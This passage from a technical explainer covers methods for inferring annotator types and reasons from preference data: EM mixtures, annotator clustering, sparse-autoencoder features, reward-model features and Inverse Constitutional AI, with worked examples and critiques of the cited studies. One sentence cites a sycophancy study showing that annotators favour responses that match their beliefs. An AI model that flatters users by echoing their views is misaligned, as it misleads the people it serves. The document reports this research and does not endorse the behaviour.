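The sum over types is outside the product over one annotator's choices because she keeps the same type across comparisons, so all her choices are evidence about it. If the sum were inside the product, each comparison would have its own type, and it would no longer matter which annotator made the comparison. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) works roughly this way, on batches of individual comparisons, and its "experts" are closer to kinds of comparison than to kinds of person.

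An experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows why it matters whether preferences come from one annotator or several. One dataset came from two simulated annotators, one who liked short texts and one who liked long ones. Another came from a single simulated annotator who liked both but not medium lengths. Training assumed a single annotator in both cases. The model trained on the first dataset often wrote medium-length texts, while the model trained on the second wrote both short and long ones.

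Fitting the scores would be easy if the types were known, and the reverse is also true. Expectation-maximization, or EM, therefore alternates between the two. It starts from a guess at each type's scoring function. In the E-step, it computes the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

γᵢₖ = pₖLᵢₖ / Σₗ pₗLᵢₗ

Here Lᵢₖ is the inner product above, the probability of all of annotator i's choices under type k. The M-step refits each type's scores to everyone's comparisons, weighting annotator i's comparisons by γᵢₖ, and sets pₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over annotators. The two steps repeat until the values converge. An exact update never lowers L, but the procedure can converge to a suboptimal solution, so the result depends on the starting guess.

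### One update by hand

Suppose only length matters, and two equally common types of annotator give it weights of +1 and −1. If one response is a unit longer than the other, the first type picks the longer one with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and the second with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. An annotator judges four such pairs and picks the longer response in three.

- First type: 0.731³ × 0.269 = 0.105
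- Second type: 0.269³ × 0.731 = 0.014

Since the types are equally common, the probability that she belongs to the first is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.014), or about 0.88. Working with odds is quicker. Each choice of the longer option multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, and each choice of the shorter option divides them by e. She chose the longer option two more times than the shorter one, so the odds that she belongs to the first type are e², or about 7.4 to 1.

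The M-step needs more than one person, so this example adds an annotator who picks the shorter response in all four pairs. His probability of belonging to the first type is 0.018. The first type's share of the population falls from 0.5 to the average of 0.88 and 0.018, which is 0.45. Its new weight depends on how often its members pick the longer response, with each annotator's choices counted in proportion to his probability of membership. The longer choices total 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 out of 4 × (0.88 + 0.018) = 3.60, or 73.5 percent, which gives a weight of ln(0.735/0.265) = 1.02. For the second type, the share is 8.1 percent and the new weight is −2.43.

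In the next E-step, the first annotator's probability of belonging to the first type rises from 0.88 to 0.994, although she has made no further choices. It rises because the second type has moved toward the other annotator and now fits her choices badly. These probabilities are valid only if everyone belongs to one of the two types.

### Types in language-model training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used a mixture to protect minorities. They first showed that a single reward model can predict a small group's choices poorly. With two groups of equal size, the model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model predicted 72 percent of the larger group's choices but only 42 percent of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

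Their remedy fits one reward model per type with a cruder form of EM, which assigns each annotator entirely to the type that fits best. The annotator in the example would count only toward the first type. When a type temporarily has few members, its reward model can overfit to them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, therefore let every user count a little toward the other types too. They used good-or-bad ratings of simulated robot movements, not pairwise comparisons.

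Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever type was currently worst off. On one pair of groups, the trained model beat its starting model in 57.5 percent of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60 percent by the second's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model, fitted to data with a ten-to-one split between the groups, reached 55 and 45 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each figure a standard error of about 7 points, so only the gain for the second group, the minority, is large enough to take seriously. *MPO* (2025) criticizes the approach as unstable and computationally demanding.

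The EM procedure assigned all 60 training users to the right group by its fourth round. But GPT-4 simulated those users from a written description of what each group prefers, so the reason behind each group's choices was set before the experiment began. The researchers also fixed the number of groups at two.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies EM to direct preference optimization. It trains a separate copy of the chatbot for each type of annotator. A response's score for a type is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that type's copy to its probability under the original chatbot. The E-step uses these scores to compute the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. The M-step trains every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each one by the probability that its annotator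 belongs to that copy's type.

They simulated 1,500 users from opinion polls in four countries. They drew each user's answers to 32 questions from her country's distribution of answers, and for each question they picked another answer at random as the rejected one. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
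| Types found by EM | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| One model per country, countries known | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

Even a method given every user's country gained only about one point on average over a single model, so grouping users into types could explain little in these data. The EM version separated chosen from rejected answers by wider score margins than even that method did. The wider margins probably reflect greater confidence without greater accuracy. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the EM version may have found further structure within each country, but the simulation drew every answer separately from the national poll, so users within a country had no lasting differences to find.

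EM also needs enough choices from each person. In another simulation, each user made a single comparison and two of the three types had exactly opposite tastes. Accuracy for those two types was 52 and 55 percent. This is consistent with a theorem by Chidambaram and colleagues, which shows that such data cannot determine the mixture.

Neither study tested its types on real annotators' choices. Eldagla and colleagues' null result on Community Alignment gives some reason to doubt that real annotators fall into such types, because their personal deviations should have detected a few types whose tastes differed strongly along directions in the embedding.

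### Clustering annotators directly

A mixture model groups annotators by the scoring function that explains their choices. Another method uses no scoring function and groups annotators whose labels agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* with labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Annotators in these datasets don't compare texts but assign each one a category, such as "positive" or "hate".

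For each pair of annotators, they took the texts that both had labelled and computed how well the labels agreed, usually with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators agree on 80 percent of texts and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.6. The results go in a table with a row and a column for every annotator. Belay and colleagues subtracted each similarity from 1 to get a distance, then grouped the annotators with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters.

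They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who had labelled any one text, which was usually three, and preferred an odd number to avoid ties when the clusters vote. The number of clusters therefore depends on how many labels the project had paid for, not on how many different outlooks the annotators held.

Of the 40 datasets, 15 had enough annotators for clustering to make sense. In 11 of these, a vote among models trained on the clusters outperformed a vote among models trained on individual annotators. One of the largest gains was for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where eleven annotators formed three clusters and the score rose from 24 to 51 on a scale of 100. One of the eleven supplied 46 percent of the labels and another 4 percent. Belay and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the larger training sets that clusters provide. Randomly formed groups would also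 have larger training sets, so showing that agreement between members matters would require comparing the clusters with such groups.

The scoring also limits what the result can show about perspectives. Belay and colleagues compared the final predictions with the majority label for each text, so a cluster with a distinctive minority view improved the score only when it made the vote match the majority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes scoring against majority labels as common even in research that aims to preserve disagreement.

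Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, also worked with category labels, but clustered individual judgments instead of people. In one dataset, 784 annotators marked sentences from news articles as biased or unbiased. In another, 398 annotators agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral on sentences about global warming. The researchers trained a network to predict each annotator's label from the sentence and the annotator's ID number, without any demographic information. They then compressed the network's internal representation of each judgment and clustered the results with k-means, so one person's judgments could end up in several clusters.

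They looked at who the annotators were only after forming the clusters. They called a cluster prototypical if its mix of political leanings or education levels differed from the whole dataset's by more than 10 percent. In the best configuration for the news data, 7 of 19 clusters were prototypical for politics and 4 for education. Their search allowed at most 19 clusters, so 19 may not be the number that best fits the data.

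A match between clusters and demographics is weak confirmation by itself. Another algorithm tried on the news data produced 862 clusters, more than there were annotators, and every cluster was prototypical and perfectly uniform in politics and education. Clusters that small are bound to be uniform, since many will contain the judgments of only one or two people.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also clusters pairwise preferences directly. It divides its data into three groups with k-means and then trains a reward model for each. The clusters matched the true groups with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper attributes the imperfect match to the groups differing in style rather than meaning, a difference the embeddings evidently captured only in part.

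### Annotators who choose alike for different reasons

Two annotators comparing responses to the ibuprofen question might both usually pick the shorter answer, one because long answers tend to contain more mistakes and the other because he thinks worried patients stop reading. If the short answers are also the accurate ones, a mixture model with one type for each reason would give each choice the same probability under both types. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an annotator's probability of belonging to either type stays at its prior value, however many comparisons she makes. In practice, the fitted model will have one type for both of them.

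An annotator's choices can distinguish between the two reasons only on pairs where the reasons favor different responses, such as a short answer with a mistake and a long answer without one. If the types differ as much on these pairs as in the worked example, three choices out of four that match her type would raise its probability to 0.88. But if only one pair in fifty is of this kind, she must compare about 200 pairs to make those four choices.

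Conversely, any method that groups people by their choices will separate two annotators who share a value but choose differently because their beliefs about patients differ. A type is therefore a group of people who choose alike among the responses offered. Its members may have different reasons, and people outside it may share a reason with them.

### Careless annotators and uneven assignments

An annotator who flips a coin for each pair fits neither type in the model with weights of +1 and −1. After four pairs, the model will still assign one type a probability of at least 88 percent, unless the annotator picked the longer response exactly twice, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. More data makes this error more likely. After 100 pairs, the model assigns one type a probability of at least 88 percent in 92 cases out of 100, and more than 99 percent in about 62.

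A third type that gives length a weight of zero would include the annotators who choose at random. It would also include careful annotators who judge by accuracy, if accuracy is unrelated to length in their pairs and length is the model's only feature. Showing people the same pair twice would help to distinguish the two groups, since careful annotators should repeat their choices more often. Inconsistency does not prove that someone wasn't trying, though. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.

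Disagreement can also pass for error. *RE-PO* (2025) uses EM with a different hidden variable, whether each recorded choice is correct. It assumes one true scoring function for everybody and gives each annotator a reliability η. If d is the true score of A minus that of B, the probability that she chooses A is

η σ(d) + (1 − η) σ(−d)

For an annotator with η = 0 this is σ(−d), the same probability as for a type whose scores are the reverse of everyone else's. So two models can make identical predictions about a person even though one treats them as a member of a minority and the other as someone who is always wrong. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and recommend checks that do not rely on agreement between annotators, such as completion times and control questions on which no reasonable person would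 disagree. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead infers each user's attentiveness from their past choices between responses from two different models. When attentiveness is inferred from preferences, a person with unusual tastes might look inattentive.

The items each annotator happened to see can also create clusters. Two people may have the same tastes, preferring long answers about programming and short ones about medicine. If one sees mostly programming questions and the other mostly medical ones, a model that scores only length will put them in opposite types. Chidambaram and colleagues rule this out by assuming that prompts are unrelated to type. That assumption holds if a company assigns prompts at random, but it fails on a site like LMArena, where visitors write their own.

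Agreement-based clustering also cannot compare two annotators who share no items, a case Belay and colleagues leave open. A mixture model can compare them because its scoring functions apply to any response, but it then depends on those functions being right. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) points to the same weakness in collected preference datasets, where each user makes few comparisons and these may cover only part of the range of prompts. Vitsakis and colleagues saw a related failure when they compressed their data with principal component analysis and the clusters formed mostly around individual ID numbers or similar sentences. Community Alignment would allow a useful check, which is to fit the types on prompts that people saw separately and test whether those types predict choices on prompts that everyone saw.

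### Naming a cluster

EM numbers the types arbitrarily, so someone has to examine each type and name it. In the simulations, the researchers already knew what to call each one. With real annotators, a name is a new hypothesis, which can be wrong even if the cluster is stable and predicts choices well.

Republicans made up 66 percent of one cluster in Vitsakis and colleagues' data on global warming, compared with 21 percent of the dataset, and people with higher degrees were also overrepresented. The cluster's judgments included agreement that oil sands cause only 0.001 percent of greenhouse emissions, agreement that current climate predictions could be wrong, and disagreement that eco-towns could be an inspiring blueprint. The researchers described the cluster as indicative of a well-informed audience, since its members took a position on technical claims that others marked as neutral. But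 someone who wanted to play down climate change would have labelled those three sentences the same way, so the labels may show only an attitude, not knowledge.

Demographic names have a different weakness, because they identify who is in a cluster but don't explain why those people chose as they did. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about an individual from the group's average. Fleisig and colleagues note that demographic differences explain only part of annotators' disagreement, and that the rest can have mundane causes. They mention Venezuelan workers who seemed to mislabel images because the Spanish translations of some English words cover slightly different sets of objects. If these workers formed a cluster, it might be mistaken for a cultural perspective, though a better translation of the instructions would remove it.

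Even if a type's name correctly describes why most of its members choose as they do, it may not be true of a particular annotator. Suppose 80 percent of the first type pick longer answers because they want detail, and nobody in the second type does. The annotator in the worked example belongs to the first type with probability 0.88, so the probability that she picks longer answers for that reason is about 0.88 × 0.8, or 0.70. The 80 percent figure would have to come from a source other than the choices, such as asking a sample of the type's members.

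## Reasons as measurable features of the responses

Methods based on types or latent vectors start from differences between annotators, which researchers must then interpret. Researchers can also start from differences between the responses. If a program can list in words how two responses typically differ, a simple regression can estimate how strongly each difference is associated with a response being chosen. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, applies this procedure to seven datasets.

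### Measurable and expressed preferences

A preference record comes about in three stages. Someone writes a prompt p, a model or a person produces the responses A and B, and an annotator supplies the label y that says which is better. The probability of the whole record is the product

P(p) × P(A, B | p) × P(y | A, B, p)

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between responses A and B, which depends only on the first two factors. They call it an expressed preference if it also predicts y.

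A developer can therefore check what a dataset can measure before paying for labels. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, and the responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model told to make them diverse. They look alike but differ in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or give practical steps. An annotator's dislike of luxury travel tips can therefore show up in Community Alignment but hardly in PRISM.

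### From two texts to a coefficient

The first step turns each response into an embedding and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features from these differences. For each pair, it computes 32 values, keeps only the strongest (four on average) and sets the rest to zero. It multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction in embedding space and adds the results. Training adjusts the network until this sum is close to the original difference. This step does not use the annotators' choices. The sign of a value shows which response has more of the feature. For the two answers about ibuprofen, a feature for bullet points might have the value −2, because B has them and A does not, while a feature for jokes would be zero.

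Using 32 features is a judgment call. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features gave 24 distinct ones with usable descriptions, while one with 128 gave 72. Across the datasets, the longer lists predicted choices no better, but they show that 32 features only summarize how the responses differ.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples, producing five descriptions. To test each one, another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the best description of each feature and discard the feature if that description's correlation is not statistically significant.

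On average, 19.6 of the 32 features survived, compared with 4.9 when principal component analysis replaced the autoencoder. But the mean fidelity was only 0.33, so a description is a rough label for the number that enters the regression. A small change in a label can matter a great deal when the label is read as a reason. Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and matched each feature to its nearest counterpart. Most of the matches they print are close, but one pairs a description about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with one about answering briefly without specifics. An annotator could approve of the first on moral grounds and mark down the second as unhelpful.

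The third step brings in the choices. For each feature j, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(y = 1) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here y = 1 means that the annotator chose A, σ is the logistic function, zⱼ is the feature's value, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Both zⱼ and ℓ are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The model includes the term γℓ because annotators often favor longer responses, and without it the regressions would attribute the effect of length to many features. Each feature has its own regression, so the same choices can be attributed to two features that tend to occur together.

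In Community Alignment, the feature "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" has an average coefficient of −0.37 across annotators. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature therefore multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by e^(−0.37), or 0.69. (The paper has "log-odds" here where it should have "odds".) A response with an even chance of being chosen would drop to about 41 percent.

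Movva and colleagues also report a more intuitive figure, the change in A's predicted win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does, at equal length. For prose, it is −48 percentage points. Because the order of the responses is random, this means the prose response wins about 26 percent of the time and the list about 74 percent. The effect looks bigger than the coefficient suggests because the feature is zero in 84 percent of pairs and usually well over one standard deviation from zero in the rest.

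### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance in a random pair where the annotator chose A than in a random pair where the annotator chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset, starting from Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the 32 features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

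| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

This is a good result for a method that describes each pair with about four numbers, except on HH-RLHF. About two thirds of the average gap between the features and the reward model remains when the regression uses the full embeddings. Most of what the features miss is therefore either absent from the embeddings or beyond what a linear model can extract from them, rather than lost in compression. Movva and colleagues suspect that part of it is whether a response is correct for its prompt. They had already removed questions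 with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. An annotator might reject the longer ibuprofen answer solely because of its false claim about food, and the 32 features might not capture that reason at all.

Features that predict preferences better can also be harder to interpret. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used the same kind of autoencoder to study language models that act as judges. Of the 32 features it produced, 18 had adequate descriptions, and the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.66. Taking features instead from a network trained to predict the judges' choices raised the AUC to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of the 32 features could be described.

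Movva and colleagues had three outside machine-learning researchers rate 47 of the predictive features. The researchers found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings show that the descriptions are readable, but they are little evidence that the descriptions are true of the annotators. The explanations that some annotators wrote are more relevant evidence, and 60 percent of them matched at least one of the pair's active features.

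### Features that reverse between datasets

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features cannot be compared directly across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore chose a dozen general descriptions and had a language model mark which response fitted each one better in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Some of the traits described raise a response's predicted win rate in one dataset and lower it in another. A flippant joke raises it on Reddit and LMArena but lowers it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms raises it on Reddit and lowers it on Community Alignment. An informal tone raises it strongly on LMArena, while in PRISM the dislike of informality is the largest effect of all.

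The differences between the Reddit and PRISM results do not necessarily mean that Reddit users and PRISM participants have opposed tastes, because the datasets differ in much more than their people. The Reddit data contain no annotators in the usual sense. Each record pairs two comments written by forum users, and the "chosen" comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss contentious subjects. The same person might upvote a joke under a cooking post and mark one down in a conversation about abortion, with the same view of when jokes are welcome. A coefficient averages over the prompts in a dataset, so a different mix of prompts can reverse it.

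Developers often pool such datasets to train one reward model, and the reversals may lead it to learn a compromise, as in the example of the medium-length summaries.

### Annotators who weigh a feature differently

A pooled coefficient can also hide differences between people who worked on the same task. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could give every annotator a a separate slope for feature j:

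P(y = 1) = σ(α + βⱼₐzⱼ + γℓ), with βⱼₐ drawn from a normal distribution with mean βⱼ and variance τⱼ²

One method fits a regression to each annotator's choices, then pools the slopes to separate real variation between annotators from the noise in each estimate. The standard deviation τⱼ measures how much the effect of feature j varies between annotators. A feature can have an average effect near zero because annotators disagree about it or because hardly any of them care about it. Whether a response discusses food has a mean effect of 0.02 and a τ of 0.07, so hardly any annotators care about it.

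Annotators differ most over prose in place of lists. Its mean slope is −0.37 and its τ is 0.42, almost twice the next largest τ. Most annotators dislike it, but if the slopes are normally distributed, the share above zero is Φ(−0.37/0.42), or about 19 percent with these rounded figures. The paper gives 18 percent.

This percentage is inferred from the shape of the curve, since nobody counted the annotators who prefer prose. Other shapes fit the same mean and standard deviation. The mean would still be −0.37 and the standard deviation 0.42 if 10 percent of annotators had a slope of 0.89 and the rest −0.51, or if 30 percent had a slope of 0.27 and the rest −0.64. There is stronger evidence for the ranking of features by how much annotators differ over them. Movva and colleagues estimated τ separately in two halves of the annotator pool, and the rankings agreed closely. The preference for prose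 also varied with age, education and gender.

They then tested whether knowing an annotator's slope helps predict new choices. They fitted a general model to annotators with few comparisons. For each of the others, they started from the general value and adjusted only the slope for prose, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by at most 1.1 percent. When only a few conversations were available, it helped to pick those in which the responses differed most in format.

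The gain is small, but Eldagla and colleagues found none on the same dataset when they fitted a whole direction in embedding space for each annotator. Estimating one number takes far less data than estimating hundreds, and the researchers who estimated just one had picked the feature on which people differ most. Movva and colleagues see another advantage in adjusting features one by one. A developer can let a chatbot learn that a user likes paragraphs without letting it learn which political opinions she likes to hear.

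### Attributes chosen in advance

Before methods of this kind, researchers listed the features themselves, and many still do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to compare each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a Bayesian logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

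A fixed list of features suits a specific question. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations affect judgments of scientific answers. Across 12,249 comparisons, controlling for length and for how much unique content each answer had, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance of being chosen. The same increase in the variety of sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance. An autoencoder with 32 features might never separate number from variety, since answers with more citations often cite more sources.

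Researchers can also add attributes that an embedding lacks. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model score the accuracy of every response in 128,317 Arena comparisons, and put the score into a choice model along with 13 features of style and tone. Accuracy was the attribute people valued most. They assumed that a less accurate answer is never better, all else being equal, but let the importance of accuracy vary between users. Leaving out the score could make features that tend to accompany accuracy look more important than they are.

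A fixed list of features leaves out any that its makers did not think of. In PRISM, participants reported how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that features missing from that survey, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with response ratings as text-based proxies for the seven attributes.

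Regressions on learned and fixed lists usually assume the special case of Dietrich and List's theory in which each feature has one fixed weight. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that when this assumption is false and some combinations of features are much more common than others, a linear regression can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance. For a simpler distortion, suppose an annotator judges each response by whichever is worse, its accuracy or its clarity, and gives the two equal importance. If nearly all the responses she sees are accurate but many are unclear, the regression will assign weight to clarity and almost none to accuracy.

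### Features inside a reward model

Two other methods also use sparse autoencoders, but they look for features in a model's internal activity instead of in the differences between texts. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM. They first trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it read ordinary web text, then placed it inside the reward model, so that the score of a response is a weighted sum of its features:

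r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

The larger version of SARM has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. One feature that responds to harmful advice has a negative weight, and one that responds to calculations and programming has a positive weight. Changing the weight of a safety feature raised the scores of safe answers to risky requests and left other scores almost unchanged. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, slightly above the much larger models in the comparison.

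The sum shows exactly how SARM reaches a score, but it explains only the model. No regression on human choices can explain a person's judgments so exactly. If SARM ranks two responses in the opposite order from an annotator, the sum explains a ranking that she rejects. Even when they agree, the model may have relied on something she never noticed. The feature names can also mislead. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but the examples that activate it include a routine closing line inviting further questions.

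*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the preference labels to select features. It runs chosen and rejected responses through a language model with an existing autoencoder and counts how often each feature is active. A feature active in 40 percent of chosen responses and 25 percent of rejected ones would have a separation score of 0.15. The method keeps the 128 features that lean most towards chosen responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones, and a small network turns them into a score. It trains less than 1 percent as many parameters as the usual methods. The selected features are informative about the labels, but the labels need not come from annotators' preferences. For one of the three tests, Liu and colleagues built the pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with known true and false answers.

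Such features may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know what a chatbot will learn from a dataset. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses, so that developers can block unwanted ones before training. For this purpose, a concept need not have influenced any annotator, because a model can learn a feature that did not cause people's choices, as Movva and colleagues point out.

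### From correlation to cause

Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not cause annotators' choices, and the same caution applies to regressions on fixed attributes. Controlling for length removes one rival explanation but leaves many others. For example, annotators in Community Alignment might prefer responses with lists because they like lists, or because those responses also tend to be more practical.

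The intervention test can help tell such explanations apart. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) applies a test of this kind to language models' own preferences among numbers and among names. Larger numbers often have larger digit sums, so ordinary comparisons can confuse the two features. The test therefore used pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. A regression fitted to the original choices predicted the win rates in these pairs well, with a correlation of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names.

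That is encouraging for regression as a method, but it may not carry over to people comparing chatbot responses. A number has few properties, and the researchers could list the relevant ones. Some features of a response are almost as easy to isolate. For example, an editor could turn the bullet points of the longer ibuprofen answer into paragraphs with nearly the same words and show annotators both versions. Community Alignment annotators favor responses that emphasize "actionable steps" over advice about mindset, and this feature is harder to isolate because swapping one for the other changes what the response tells the user to do.

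## Reasons written as principles and rubrics

The sparse-feature method finds a difference between responses and then puts it into words, whereas other methods start with the words. In these methods, a language model reads some recorded choices, proposes sentences that would explain them, such as "choose the more concise answer", and then judges pairs by those sentences. A match between its verdicts and the annotators' choices suggests that the sentences state the annotators' reasons, but the model has already learned a good deal about what people like, so it might have matched the choices without the sentences.

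### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgments to the list. Let p be the recorded choices and p_M(c) the choices a language model M makes when told to follow the list c. The problem is then to

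choose c to maximize agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Because the formula includes M, the best list for one model may not be the best for another.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one pair at a time, with the chosen response marked, and proposes rules that could explain the choice.
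2. **Cluster.** K-means groups rules with similar embeddings.
3. **Sample.** The program keeps one rule at random from each cluster.
4. **Test.** A language model reads every pair and, for each rule, votes for one of the responses or marks the rule as not applicable.
5. **Filter.** The program drops rules that apply to fewer than 10 percent of pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

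Suppose an annotator has compared ten pairs of medical answers, and three candidate principles reach the testing step. A tick means the principle favors the answer she chose, a cross means it favors the other one, and a dash means it doesn't apply.

| Choose the answer that… | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is shorter | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 − 3 = 4 |
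| refers the user to a pharmacist | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| is friendlier | ✓ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | – | ✗ | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The filter drops friendliness and keeps brevity and the pharmacist principle, which tie even though brevity is right 70 percent of the time and the pharmacist principle is always right. The two conflict on pairs 8, 9 and 10, and the list doesn't rank them. A model that puts the pharmacist principle first reproduces all ten choices, while one that puts brevity first reproduces seven.

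*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the method's inventors, measured how much this gap matters. It compared a language model told to follow a list with a simple majority vote of the principles on the same list. Across three datasets and six model set-ups, the two agreed on only 73 percent of pairs. The researchers also tried discarding weak principles early and rewriting middling ones using counterexamples. This raised the agreement to 78 percent, but the language model's accuracy on annotators' choices rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 percent. Much of what such a list appears to explain therefore depends on how the model fills in the missing priorities.

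### Agreement before and after

Findeis and colleagues measured how often a model reproduced the choices with and without the extracted principles. Four people judged each of the 648 comparisons in AlpacaEval, one of their datasets. The figures are percentages averaged over six runs. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the invented rules and GPT-4o for everything else.

| Choices to reproduce | Without principles | With principles | Tested on new pairs? |
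|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules on neutral matters, such as cats over dogs | 37.8 | 86.7 | No |
| Invented rules: truthful, helpful, polite | 100 | 92.2 | No |
| The same pairs with the choices reversed | 0 | 84.4 | No |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6 | 68.5 | Yes |
| AlpacaEval with the choices reversed | 26.9 | 66.4 | Yes |
| Arena user A | 83.3 | 93.1 | No |
| Arena user B | 88.9 | 94.4 | No |
| PRISM, group A | 58.3 | 77.2 | No |
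| PRISM, group B | 57.1 | 61.5 | No |

The clearest success is with the neutral rules. A model should not have learned from its training that this annotator likes cats and lemon ice cream, yet the extracted lists mention both. But the principles made GPT-4o slightly worse on the only unaltered human choices tested with new pairs.

The results for individuals are much weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. User A had made 12 choices and user B nine, so the improvement from the principles amounts to about one choice for A and half a choice for B. One of A's lists included a rule to select the response that "accurately reflects the historical timeline of The Beatles", which can fit one recorded choice and never apply again.

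The two PRISM groups were people born in different regions. Group A ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, and group B ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. The lists suggested that group A liked concise answers and that group B often wanted more detail. But for group A the researchers used only pairs that Mistral had won, so a principle could score well by describing how Mistral writes, even if the group preferred its answers for other reasons. Including pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral would have helped to separate the group's reasons from Mistral's general style.

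The wording of a principle can also come from the method rather than the annotators. The best-scoring list for AlpacaEval began with "Select the response that includes redundant information." Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously followed such a rule. One of their two standard prompts told the model that the selection was meant to find bad samples, and asked for rules that name a bad trait. This helps the model discover unflattering patterns, but it can also turn a preference for thorough answers into a preference for redundant ones, which few annotators would recognize as their reason.

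### Broad principles and narrow features

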